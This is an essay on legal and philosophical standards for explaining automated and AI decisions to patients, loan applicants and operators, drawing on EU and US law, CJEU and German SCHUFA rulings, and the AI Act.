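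However, the 16 people who succeed can be different for each question. With 15 questions and four wrong answers allowed on each, a leaflet could pass even if every participant got three questions wrong. The sample is also small. If only 70% of all users could answer a question, a random group of 20 would still reach the required 16 about 24% of the time. The test is better at exposing bad passages than at measuring how well the public understands a leaflet, and the Commission's guideline presents it as a development tool. Companies are supposed to revise the leaflet between rounds and then meet the criterion on the final version.

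The company controls much of the process. It can run the test itself or hire somebody to do it, and it decides beforehand which information is important. The Commission warns companies not to ask trivial questions or avoid serious safety issues, and the regulator receives the questions, the answers and the different versions of the leaflet. Testing in one language is normally enough, so many Europeans read a translation that nobody has tested on patients. Companies may also rely on tests of similar leaflets, such as one for a drug in the same class. In 2017, more than a decade after consultation became compulsory, the Commission reported to the European Parliament that the language in leaflets was often still too complex.

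The 90% figures come from an annex to the guideline, not from the directive. The Commission offers the annex as an illustration, and regulators can accept other methods with other success criteria. Whether the 90% criterion lasts will therefore depend on future guidance as well as on the recent reform of EU medicines law. The European Parliament approved the reform in November 2026 (Euronews' *European Parliament approves new EU medicines rules. What happens next?* (2026)), and it enters into force on 23 December, according to RAPS's *EU's new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026). The leaflet changes described in *Better shortage prevention and timelier access to medicines*, from the European consumer organisation BEUC, concern format. Packages will carry electronic information as well as paper. A country can drop the paper version after consulting patients' organisations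 and health professionals, but patients can then ask a pharmacy for a free printout. In early December 2026 the existing directive and guideline still applied.

### When a warning to the doctor is enough

American law on defective products relies more heavily on the doctor. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the manufacturer of a prescription drug or device generally fulfils its duty to warn by adequately warning the prescribing doctor, and does not also have to warn the patient. A federal appeals court coined the phrase in 1966 in *Sterling Drug v. Cornish*, a case about a drug that damaged a patient's eyesight. Most states now follow the doctrine.

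The usual justification is that only the doctor knows about both the drug and the patient. A manufacturer knows how often its blood thinner causes bleeding, but not that Mrs Jones has an ulcer and forgets her pills. She cannot lawfully get the drug without a prescription, so a warning to her doctor should reach someone who can act on it. Courts have also worried that sending patients long lists of dangers directly would frighten some of them out of treatment they need.

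This reasoning fails when no doctor is making an individual judgement. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), a nurse at a Texas public clinic gave a baby an oral polio vaccine. The package insert warned that in very rare cases the vaccine could cause polio. The nurse had read the insert but did not warn the mother, and the baby developed polio. The appeals court upheld a verdict against Wyeth, holding that because no doctor had weighed the risk for this child, the company had to make sure the family was warned. Congress later protected manufacturers of childhood vaccines from claims based solely on a failure to warn families directly, but required clinicians to hand out standard written information.

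Massachusetts made an exception for contraceptive pills in *MacDonald v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1985). The court reasoned that women often choose the pill themselves and may see a doctor about it only once a year. Carole MacDonald had a stroke after taking the pill for about three years. Her booklet warned that blood clots in organs such as the brain could be life-threatening, but did not use the word "stroke". She testified that she would not have taken the pill if she had been warned of a stroke. The jury found the warning inadequate. The trial judge set the verdict aside, but the state's highest court reinstated it. A doctor would have recognised a stroke from the description of a clot in the brain, so the same warning could have been adequate for MacDonald's doctor but not for her.

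Courts disagree about whether the learned intermediary doctrine should protect manufacturers that advertise to patients. New Jersey's Supreme Court held in *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1999) that it does not protect a manufacturer that advertises directly to consumers, as Wyeth had done with a contraceptive implant. A company that can advertise to patients can hardly argue that it has no way to warn them. The court softened the exception by presuming that a warning was adequate if it complied with federal requirements. In 2012, Texas's Supreme Court declined to make an exception for a patient who had watched a company's video about her drug, because she and her doctor had already chosen the treatment. West Virginia's highest court rejected the whole doctrine in 2007, partly because of drug advertising, but the state's legislature adopted it in 2016.

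The main criticism of the doctrine is that the patient may never receive the warning, because the manufacturer's duty ends once it has adequately warned the doctor. A patient whose doctor doesn't pass the warning on can sue the doctor for failing to disclose the risk, but that claim can also fail in a state that keeps the professional standard. The patient could then be harmed by a risk the manufacturer knew about, without having been told of it and without a claim against anyone.

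A patient may have difficulty proving causation even if the warning to her doctor was inadequate. Courts commonly ask whether a better warning would have changed the doctor's decision to prescribe. A patient who would have refused the drug can therefore lose her case if her doctor would have recommended it anyway.

Defenders can answer that informed consent law is meant to protect the patient's choice, and that a manufacturer cannot tailor its warnings to patients it has never met. That division of work is fair where consent law is strong, but the argument is much less convincing in states that let the medical profession decide what to tell patients.

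The doctrine also assumes that the doctor can understand and use the information the manufacturer gives her. That is doubtful when an AI system's workings are hidden from its users. Duffourc and Gerke (2024), in *Decoding U.S. Tort Liability in Healthcare's Black-Box AI Era*, point out that users who do not know how a system reached a recommendation may be unable to recognise and correct its errors. They expect gaps in liability in both the United States and the European Union when such a system injures a patient even though it worked as designed and its manufacturer followed the safety rules.

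### Software that the clinician can check

Congress made the clinician's ability to check a recommendation part of the legal definition of a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports clinical decisions from regulation as a device, but only if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or published studies.
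- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
- Its purpose includes enabling that professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she does not rely primarily on them.

Software that fails a condition of the exemption can still be sold, but as a device that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees and may have to review first. Where the exemption applies, the clinician's checking largely replaces the regulator's. Software that reads X-rays cannot qualify, however good its explanation, because it fails the condition about images.

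The FDA's nonbinding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies these conditions. It recommends that developers tell clinicians what the software is for, which professionals should use it and on which patients, and what information it needs and of what quality. A plain-language description should cover the general method, the data behind it and the results of any clinical studies, so that clinicians can judge whether the software is likely to work for their patients. The output should include relevant facts about the individual patient and point out problems such as missing data. The FDA expects this background even for complex or proprietary software, but it also asks developers to avoid overloading clinicians and to put the information that matters most to the decision first.

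The FDA wants clinicians to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching her records to the criteria in a treatment guideline. None of this requires the developer to disclose the model's internal weights.

Two of the agency's examples show what the independent-review condition requires. Both programs search a database of clinical studies, using the patient's diagnosis and demographic details, and produce a ranked list of approved drugs. The program for cancer drugs meets the condition. It gives the clinician the full study reports and a short summary of each study's strength. It also explains the ranking, identifies the studies that best match the patient and lists the drugs' warnings. The program for depression drugs fails. It shows the clinician which patient information it used but does not provide the full reports or identify the best-matching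 studies, so she cannot check the ranking.

In another of the FDA's examples, a developer has trained software on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics to suggest what should follow a mammogram. The clinician learns about the dataset, but not which parts of the radiologist's report the software uses, whether the developer tested it on separate data, or which variables most influenced the suggestion. The software therefore fails the condition and remains a device, despite the size of the dataset.

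The FDA also does not think a clinician can independently review a recommendation she must act on urgently, and time pressure increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. Software that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease may qualify for lenient treatment, while similar software that predicts a heart attack within 24 hours remains a device. The boundary is vague. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support CDS software guidance* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that the agency has still not defined "time critical". In the FDA's industry briefing, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that some software that warns of harm within 24 hours may still qualify for lenient treatment.

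The same official confirmed that software built on a language model can meet the condition if it lets the clinician review the basis of its recommendations. A fluent justification that does not reflect how the software reached its recommendation would not give her that basis.

The FDA has no equivalent for clinicians of the EU's 16 out of 20 threshold. It may ask a developer for evidence from usability tests, but it does not recommend a particular test or pass mark. Under the statute, the exemption depends on the software's purpose, so a program could qualify because it provides everything a clinician needs for a proper review, even if busy clinicians rarely carry one out. The exemption also depends on the reader's profession. If the cancer program gave the same ranked list and evidence directly to patients, it would be a device, no matter how well they understood the information.

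## The case for the affected person's understanding

The person affected by an automated decision often knows things that nobody else involved does. A refused loan applicant may remember paying a bill that her file lists as late, and only she can decide whether to complain, change something or apply elsewhere. People who want her understanding to set the standard hold that an explanation of the decision is inadequate if she cannot use it to plan, correct errors or object, even if it satisfies an engineer. They accept that engineers and regulators need explanations of their own.

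### Informed self-advocacy

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends this view in *The Right to Explanation*. One of her examples is IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers and help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers could not find anyone to explain why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain.

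Vredenburgh argues that such cases damage people's interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent their interests to those with power over them and to pursue those interests under the rules they face. This includes having a say in the rules, planning how to meet them, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. Planning depends partly on accountability, because an applicant has little reason to spend two years improving her credit record if she cannot correct an error that would cancel the benefit.

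The interest matters most in hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, including private companies that control something people need, such as credit. The argument does not depend on AI. In Kafka's novel *The Trial*, for example, human officials never tell Josef K. the charge against him.

To turn this interest into a right, Vredenburgh also has to show that explanations protect it better than the alternatives do, and that the burden of providing them is one nobody could reasonably reject. She uses the case of Kyle Behm to answer the objection that people only need evidence of unfair treatment, which auditors can collect. Behm applied for a series of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination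 complaint. Most people in Behm's position do not have a lawyer for a father, and would probably not have realised that the result could be evidence of unfair treatment. To see that a criterion is objectionable, they need to know why the employer thinks it is relevant.

She therefore proposes two kinds of explanation. A normative explanation states the rule and the main reasons for it. A causal explanation tells people what they generally have to do to get the result they want. Both describe the rules in broad terms and leave out how the system calculated an individual result. She thinks this is often enough, and cites an Australian algorithm for detecting welfare overpayments. It treated yearly income as if it had been earned evenly across the year, so people with seasonal or irregular work received false debt notices. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct these mistakes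 without learning more about their own notices.

That worked because the claimants knew what they had earned and when. Suppose one of the two late payments on the loan applicant's record is an error. The bank could truthfully explain that it counts late payments because they predict default. She might agree with the rule and still not know that the bank had counted two late payments when she had made only one. A general rule helps people contest a decision only if they also know which facts the organisation applied it to.

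### Starting from the individual decision

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2018), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell start from the individual decision. They want an explanation to help people understand why they got a result, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what would have to change for a different result. They argue that counterfactuals can do all this without requiring anyone to understand the model's inner workings or revealing much about its design.

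Their method searches for the smallest change that would produce the desired result. If x is the applicant's real data, x′ an altered version, f the model and y′ the desired output, the computer looks for the x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises altered applications that miss the desired output, and λ sets how heavily. The second term, d, measures how far the altered application is from the real one. To make changes in euros and months comparable, the method divides each change by how much that input typically varies in the data.

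This scaling can hide the most useful answer. Our applicant needed either about 7,334 euros more income or one fewer late payment. Suppose income typically varies by 8,000 euros among the bank's applicants and late payments by one. The extra income then counts as a change of 0.92 and the late payment as a change of 1, so the income change is "nearer". If the bank's letter gave only the nearest counterfactual, she would learn only that she needed more income, even though she could have disputed the late-payment record. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, which would reduce this risk.

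Vredenburgh distinguishes her proposal from theirs. Her causal explanations would tell people what makes borrowers likely to repay, so that applicants can become more likely to repay rather than just manipulate a stand-in for it. Another 22 months at the same address would get our applicant her loan, but might not make her any more likely to repay it. This is a good reason for a bank to avoid poor stand-ins, but a weaker reason to withhold the counterfactual from an applicant it has already judged by one.

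### What is material to a refused applicant?

The test from *Montgomery* offers a way to choose among the facts a bank could tell the applicant. A patient uses information about risks to choose a treatment. The applicant cannot choose whether the bank refuses her, but she can choose to dispute the refusal, change something and reapply, try another lender or give up. A fact about an AI decision would be material if a reasonable person in her position would probably consider it significant for one of those choices, or if the deployer knew, or ought to have known, that this particular applicant probably would.

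A reasonable person whose late payments counted against her would want to know how many the bank had counted, when they happened and who reported them. She can check these details against her memory and bank statements. She would also want to know that one fewer late payment would have changed the decision, because she would then know that a dispute is worth the trouble.

These facts are material even though late payments account for only 6 of the 27 points between her and the average applicant who narrowly passed. A letter that ranked reasons by their share of that gap would put her address first. The UK Supreme Court refused to define material risks by a percentage. There is a similar reason not to define material reasons by their share of a score, since an applicant can do more about a small error than about a large item that is accurate.

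The test also excludes some information from the explanation. The number of past loans the bank used to develop its formula could matter a great deal to an auditor, but a refused applicant can rarely use it.

What the bank knows about her may add to the list. If she wrote on her application that she was about to move to another city for a better-paid job, the bank would have reason to warn her that she would lose the points for her address, although most applicants would not care. If she had already complained about the false late payment, the bank should tell her that the disputed entry decided the result, even if she never asks that exact question, just as Maree Whitaker never asked her surgeon the exact question about her good eye.

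What a bank "ought to know" about an applicant needs a limit, and a reasonable one would be what she has told the bank and what it has already used to assess her. A doctor learns about a patient's worries mostly by talking to her, but a bank may hold years of transactions from which it could infer an illness or a divorce. It should not have to profile its customers further to explain its decisions. Vredenburgh rejects fully personalised explanations partly because organisations would have to collect extensive data about individuals.

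Lenders would lose one defence under this test. Under a professional standard, a bank could argue that its letter was adequate because other responsible banks send letters that are just as short. If materiality depends on the applicant's position, common practice is not enough to show that the letter was adequate.

### Applicants who differ in language, education and stakes

In medical law, the reasonable patient is imagined in the real patient's relevant circumstances, and a reasonable applicant could be imagined in the real applicant's. More facts may be significant to a self-employed applicant whom no other lender will consider than to someone with three other offers. Vredenburgh similarly thinks that what organisations owe people depends on the stakes. She does not think the right to an explanation applies when the stakes are low. If an institution imposes serious harms or distributes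 things people are entitled to, she would rule out systems so opaque that people cannot learn how to meet the rules. She allows more abstract explanations when it distributes other benefits. She also thinks personalised explanations matter less if a government makes banks use several scoring models, presumably because a bad result from one model then excludes an applicant from fewer loans.

The sum of money involved is a poor measure of how much a decision matters to the person affected. A credit score often helps determine whether someone gets a loan, a mobile phone contract or a flat (Schebitz, 2026, *SCHUFA-Auskunft*), so an error that stops someone getting a cheap phone contract this month could stop her getting a home next month.

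Differences in language and education mainly affect how the bank should explain its decision. An applicant who reads little German needs to know about the false late payment as much as a German lawyer does. The bank should not leave it out just because it is hard to explain to her, any more than a doctor may leave out a material risk because it is hard to explain. In choosing its wording, the bank would do better to test drafts on people who find written information difficult, as is done with medicine leaflets, than to write for an imaginary average reader.

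Some people will not be able to use any letter alone. Vredenburgh would give them free experts and advocates, and illustrates the need with a pilot programme in Indiana that automated decisions about welfare eligibility. Claimants received notices refusing them benefits for "failure to cooperate". Vi Simpson, a state senator, said people used to be able to call their caseworker and find out which document or signature was missing, but now had nobody to call. For lower-stakes decisions, the expert could be an AI system that answers the applicant's questions.

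Free expert help also resolves much of the worry that accurate explanations are too complex for most people and simple ones too crude to use. But it changes the standard slightly, because she no longer has to be able to use the explanation alone, as long as she can use it with help she can actually get. If no such help exists, the bank cannot excuse an unreadable letter by saying that an expert would have understood it.

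Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that a general right to explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, although explanations can sometimes serve important purposes. Their objection is strongest where the affected person could not act on an explanation. Vredenburgh herself concedes that someone who learns why she lost a state benefit cannot overturn the decision if there is no appeals process. However, this does not count against giving reasons to an applicant who can correct her record and ask the bank to reconsider.

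### The Austrian phone contract

European data protection law has moved a long way towards the affected person's standard. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the case of the customer who was refused a phone contract.

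The contract would have cost the customer, whom the court calls CK, 10 euros a month. Dun & Bradstreet had carried out the automated assessment that led to her being refused, yet the information it gave her, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good. The company added only that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court held in October 2019 that this was not enough. The company supplied nothing more, and CK went back to court after the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that the company had already done its duty.

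An expert appointed by the Viennese court proposed that Dun & Bradstreet should disclose the data it had used about CK, its formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The company should also list scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information it disclosed.

The CJEU did not make all of that the general standard. It held that the main purpose of the explanation is to let people express their point of view on an automated decision and contest it, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it. The company must therefore explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a concise and intelligible form, even if its system is complicated. Neither a complex formula on its own nor a detailed account of every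 step meets this requirement. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result, which is close to what Wachter and colleagues had proposed.

The words "actually applied" matter as much as the demand for clarity. A simple, pleasant explanation of the score is inadequate if the company calculated it some other way. The judges said that Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain any difference between the favourable result it had shown CK and the one that led to her refusal.

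People have to use the GDPR's general right of access to check whether the underlying data are correct. Our applicant may therefore need both rights. She would find the false late payment in her file and learn from the explanation that it had changed the outcome.

The CJEU also held that the GDPR does not allow a blanket rule like the one in Austrian law, which generally denied people access where it would reveal a business secret. If a company believes an explanation would reveal a secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person should see. This stops companies from judging their own claims of secrecy, but it also means CK may have to rely on someone else's reading of the part she cannot see.

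### The SCHUFA judgments

The GDPR right has an important limit, in that it clearly applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Credit bureaus used to say that they only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the CJEU rejected that defence and held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. But refused customers could rarely see how a bank had used their scores. In *Hinweisbeschluss v. 24.06.2025* (2025), the German appeal court OLG Nürnberg still placed the burden of proof on the customer. It did not require the bureau to provide the missing information, because the bureau could not see how the bank had used the score either.

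Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered the problem in four judgments on 21 October 2026, I ZR 227/25 to I ZR 230/25. In 2023 SCHUFA had sent the four claimants their stored data and a table of the scores it had passed on over the previous year. According to Schebitz, the tables included probabilities of repayment and a risk rating for each type of data. The claimants wanted to know how the procedure behind these figures worked, and the Higher Regional Court of Dresden had largely ruled in their favour.

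SCHUFA won all four appeals, and the Dresden court must hear the cases again. But Rijo (2026) explains in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that the written reasons are much less favourable to SCHUFA than the result. Where a score decided the outcome, SCHUFA must tell the person what rating it gave each category of her data and how much each rating counted relative to the others. It cannot avoid this duty with a general claim that its method is a business secret. This is a considerable change from 2014, when the Federal Court of Justice protected the weighting of data as a secret (LG Bayreuth, *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025*, 2025).

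The judges also made it easier to prove that a score was decisive, and criticised six appeal courts for demanding too much of consumers. In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026), a critical commentary, Beata Hubrig compares the new approach to thunder and lightning, because courts will presume that a SCHUFA score caused a refusal if the refusal came soon after the bank received the score. The customer therefore no longer needs the bank's internal papers to prove the connection.

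Hubrig objects that people get the fuller explanation only after they have lost the loan or the flat. The judges also doubted whether the right covers the "base score", a general figure that SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. Their position follows fairly naturally from the CJEU's reasoning, since someone who does not yet face a decision has nothing to contest. But it protects only part of informed self-advocacy. A woman who plans to apply for a loan next year and wants to know what to improve gets less help than one a bank has already refused.

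The four disputes concerned SCHUFA's old scoring model. The company began moving to a new score with twelve criteria in spring 2026, and a new German provision on scoring took effect on 20 November. The judgments still matter because they interpret the GDPR, which also applies to the new score and to other bureaus.

### Credit law and the AI Act

The second Consumer Credit Directive gives loan applicants a more direct right. Article 18(8) applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, so a bank cannot avoid it by having an employee approve the computer's result. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The applicant can also request a review of both the assessment and the decision. This is close to ideal for the applicant with the false late payment, because the same procedure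 provides the explanation and the chance to use it. But the directive does not define what makes an explanation "comprehensible", and it generally excludes mortgages.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a broader right to an explanation. It covers many of the uses that the Act classes as high-risk, including employment, education and credit. If a decision significantly affects a person and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must, if she asks, give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be fully automated, but the right applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it may add little to the directive in credit cases.

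Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general date of application. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems but did not change that date. For the uses that Article 86 covers, the regulation postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027. This does not affect Article 86 itself, which is in Chapter IX.

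Few people may be able to rely on Article 86 yet, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rule that classifies a system as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. A claimant could argue that the Act's list of high-risk uses is clear enough by itself, but a deployer could answer that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. The deployer's reading seems stronger, although the regulation does not address the point directly.

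Older systems may be exempt for even longer. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act will generally apply to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date only if the systems' design changes significantly afterwards. If a bank puts a scoring system into service in 2027 and never significantly changes its design, its customers may never get an Article 86 explanation. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

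### American refusal notices

American law has required reasons for much longer, but it requires less detail in each one. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses her, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. It cannot just say that she fell short of the required score. An April 2026 rule ended liability for disparate impact but left this duty in place. The regulator still lets lenders name a factor without explaining how it counted against the applicant.

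Another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, may help our applicant more. If the bank relied on a credit bureau's report, the bank must name the bureau and tell her she can get a free copy and dispute errors. It must also disclose any credit score it used and the main factors that lowered the score. Once she disputes an entry, the bureau normally has 30 days to investigate.

She could therefore find the false late payment by reading her credit report, even if the bank's stated reasons were very brief. But she might not bother if the notice listed "length of residence" first and didn't show that a single late payment had decided the result. The American system gives her good tools for correcting a record, but it can leave her unsure whether the correction would change the decision.

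### Can a letter comply and still be empty?

Górski (2026) and a review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber (2026) raise the main legal objection to these rights, that an explanation can comply with the law and tell people almost nothing. The organisation that made the decision also writes the explanation, and every detail it includes gives the applicant more to dispute. Under Article 86, a deployer might claim to have described the "main elements" of a decision by writing that its system had calculated a score that was too low. Dun & Bradstreet's statement about "equal weighting" was hardly more informative.

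The best reply is that the CJEU requires an explanation to help the affected person contest the decision. A company whose letter does not do this has not complied, however closely the wording follows the regulation. The materiality test would make this requirement more precise, because courts would have to decide which facts the person needed. Courts could still make the right meaningless by accepting whatever lenders usually write, much as English courts once accepted whatever responsible doctors usually disclosed.

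A better legal standard would not solve the problem of enforcement. CK won a final judgment in 2019 and was still trying to get an explanation in 2025. Few people would fight that long over a contract worth 10 euros a month, so companies can often send an inadequate explanation without much risk.

Regulators could catch some of these letters before they reach customers by testing them on volunteers, as the EU does with medicine leaflets. They could invent an applicant with one real late payment and one false one, give volunteers her true payment history and the bank's letter, and ask what she should do next. If the letter said only "late payments", most volunteers couldn't tell that anything was wrong.

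## The case for the operator's understanding

Those who put the operator first point out that the operator is often the last person who can stop a wrong output before it does harm. A bank's letter of reasons reaches a loan applicant after the bank has refused her, but the loan officer sees the score earlier. If he notices that one of her two late payments is an error, he can correct the record without her having to contest a refusal. The operator may also have information the software lacks, such as what a patient said that morning. They also make a moral argument, that nobody can take responsibility for a decision without access to its grounds. On this view, an explanation is adequate if it enables a competent operator to judge whether to accept the output.

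### Who is responsible for rejecting April?

*From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) develops the moral argument through an invented case in which April, a Black woman, applies for a management job and Herbert is the personnel manager. If Herbert rejects April because of her race and gender, he is to blame. If a fully automated system ranks her last for the same reasons, there may be nobody to blame, because no person made the decision. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

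Baum and colleagues want to close the gap partly because a manager who may face blame has an incentive to be careful. Also, unlike the victim of a natural disaster, April was harmed by a system that people set up and used, so she should be able to demand an apology or amends from someone.

It may be hard to blame the developers instead, because many people contribute to such a system and perhaps none of them could have foreseen this result. Even the least biased system possible might treat a few applicants unfairly, and in that case its developers would have done nothing wrong. Baum and colleagues conclude that a person should usually make the final decision. They allow exceptions where the stakes are very low, as with film recommendations, or where there is no time to hand over control, as with some self-driving cars.

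Putting Herbert in charge does not close the gap by itself. People are directly responsible for an action only if they can know what they are doing. Someone who turns on a light and, by a freak accident, electrocutes a neighbour is responsible for flipping the switch but not for the electrocution. Similarly, if Herbert follows an accredited system that has a hidden bias, he knows that he is rejecting April but cannot know that he is discriminating against her. But if an explanation showed that her college, hobbies and postcode had counted heavily, he might recognise a historically Black college and a mostly Black neighbourhood, and check how the system had ranked similar candidates.

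The argument is strongest when Herbert and the software disagree. Suppose he puts April among the top three candidates and the software does not. The software may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert cannot tell which, so Baum and colleagues think it would be arbitrary to follow either his own judgment or the software's. If he and the software agree, the recommendation has made no difference. They argue that without explanations, a human reviewer is either pointless or unable to decide responsibly.

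This dilemma is too simple, because Herbert has a good reason to defer to the software if it has usually been right when they disagreed. Baum and colleagues concede in a note that track records sometimes settle the matter, but reply that Herbert's and the software's records may be equally good or impossible to establish. A company rarely learns how the people it rejected would have performed. They could also have pointed out that a good track record doesn't protect April, since Herbert could defer to an excellent system for good reasons and still have no idea that he was discriminating against her.

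Herbert also needs a different kind of explanation than a refused applicant does. Baum and colleagues want him to see which considerations counted for and against April, how strongly, and whether any of them cancelled another, so that he can work out whether he disagrees with the software about a fact, such as her work experience, or about what the fact implies. In one version of the story, April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. Herbert would learn from a counterfactual that the software would have recommended April if there had been no bribe. He still would not know whether the software had treated the bribe as evidence of bad character or as merely cancelling the value of her degree, and he might accept one reason and reject the other.

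A neural network may contain nothing that corresponds neatly to such reasons. Baum and colleagues suggest building a simpler model that behaves like the original on similar cases and reading the reasons from that. Their argument therefore depends on the simpler model being faithful to the original. If it leaves out April's postcode, Herbert will wrongly believe he understands the decision, and his company will be able to blame him for a problem he never had a fair chance to notice.

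### A doctor's duty to follow the software

Negligence law raises the same issue in a practical form, because a patient might sue a doctor for ignoring correct software or for following incorrect software. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, considers both kinds of claim under English law. She separates "pre-deployment transparency", the information a doctor needs before using a tool, from "post-deployment interpretability", the help a doctor needs to understand a particular output. Her analysis covers diagnostic and predictive software but not generative AI.

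Berz rejects the idea that doctors must defer to software because it is more accurate than they are on average. Such software may be no more accurate than a particular doctor, and it may do worse on patients who were rare in its training data. In her view, doctors have a duty to use a tool only after regulators have approved it, a body that issues health service guidance, such as NICE, has endorsed it, and doctors have learned its scope, data and limitations. A doctor who then declines to use it should have to explain why, and unease alone would not be enough.

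A duty to follow a particular output also requires that the doctor be able to understand, in clinical terms, why the software produced it. Berz proposes that a screen displaying "malignancy risk: 0.72" should also show the features that drove the estimate, such as the lesion's size and growth rate, along with the range of uncertainty and whether the patient is unlike those in the training data.

Doctors who follow an endorsed tool are not normally negligent, but they can be if they ignore warning signs. If the software highlights part of a scan that does not fit its suggested diagnosis, a doctor who does not investigate further may be negligent. If the possible harm is grave and she can see no rationale at all for the output, she may have to order conventional tests. Berz adds that if those tests confirm the output, the doctor may rely on it, however inscrutable it is. An independent check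 can therefore sometimes substitute for an explanation.

She also wants doctors to record how they interpreted the software's advice, because courts may hold a missing record against whoever should have kept it. In one English case, an employer had not done compulsory noise assessments, so the court looked more favourably on the injured worker's evidence. A hospital that cannot show how its staff weighed an AI output could be treated similarly.

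### Knowing why and knowing when

An operator can know why the software produced an output without knowing how often such outputs are wrong, or vice versa. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, describes two positions on which kind of knowledge doctors need. Under the Validation View, a doctor may use an opaque system if it has passed the kind of testing required for drugs and medical devices, just as doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody understands. Under the Explanation View, the doctor also needs to know why the system produced this output.

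An example from Berz shows how much the error rate matters. Suppose 1% of women who have a routine mammogram have breast cancer, and the test detects 90% of cancers but wrongly flags 9% of healthy women. Among 1,000 women, the test flags 9 of the 10 with cancer and about 89 of the 990 without it. A flagged woman therefore has only about a 9% chance of having cancer, although radiologists may intuitively put it at 90%. To correct that mistake, the doctor needs to know the error rate and how common the disease is. Even a perfectly faithful account of what triggered the flag would not correct it.

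But she cannot use the error rate to work out which 9 of the 98 flagged women have cancer. For that she needs information about each woman, which an explanation may help her find. Explanations of images often do this badly. A heat map colours the areas of a scan that most influenced the output, but it does not show what the software detected there. Holm calls this the interpretability gap, and notes that doctors are likely to fill it by assuming the software detected whatever they find important.

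Holm still favours explanations where doctor and patient decide together. If an opaque system recommends removing both of a patient's breasts, the doctor cannot say why this is likely to work better than the alternatives. The example is powerful, but the patient wants a medical reason for the operation. That reason might come from trials and her own test results, and it need not match the software's calculation.

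What an operator needs to know therefore depends on the decision she is making. To decide whether to use a system for a type of case, and how much weight to give it, she mainly needs to know when it fails. To decide whether to override a particular output, she needs information about that case that she can check.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act covers both, but its requirements are stricter for a system's limitations than for its reasons. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the provider's instructions to the deployer must state the system's purpose, the accuracy it achieved in testing, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The instructions must cover performance on specific groups of people only "when appropriate". They must describe any features that help to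 explain the output, and include information that helps deployers interpret it, only "where applicable".

CERRE criticised the 2021 proposal for the Act because it required explanations of the system as a whole but not of individual outputs, which CERRE considered essential for effective oversight. The final wording only partly addresses that criticism, because a provider whose system does not explain individual outputs could argue that it has nothing "applicable" to describe.

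Article 14 deals with the people who oversee the system. As the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out, the provider must supply a high-risk system in such a way that they are able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
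- stop the system safely.

These are mostly abilities, and the Act does not say how often an overseer must succeed in using them. Awareness of automation bias also probably does little to prevent it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on providers and does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. If a bank expects a loan officer to clear 60 files an hour, the officer may not have time to follow even the best instructions.

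Most of Article 14 only makes human checking possible, but the Act requires it for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

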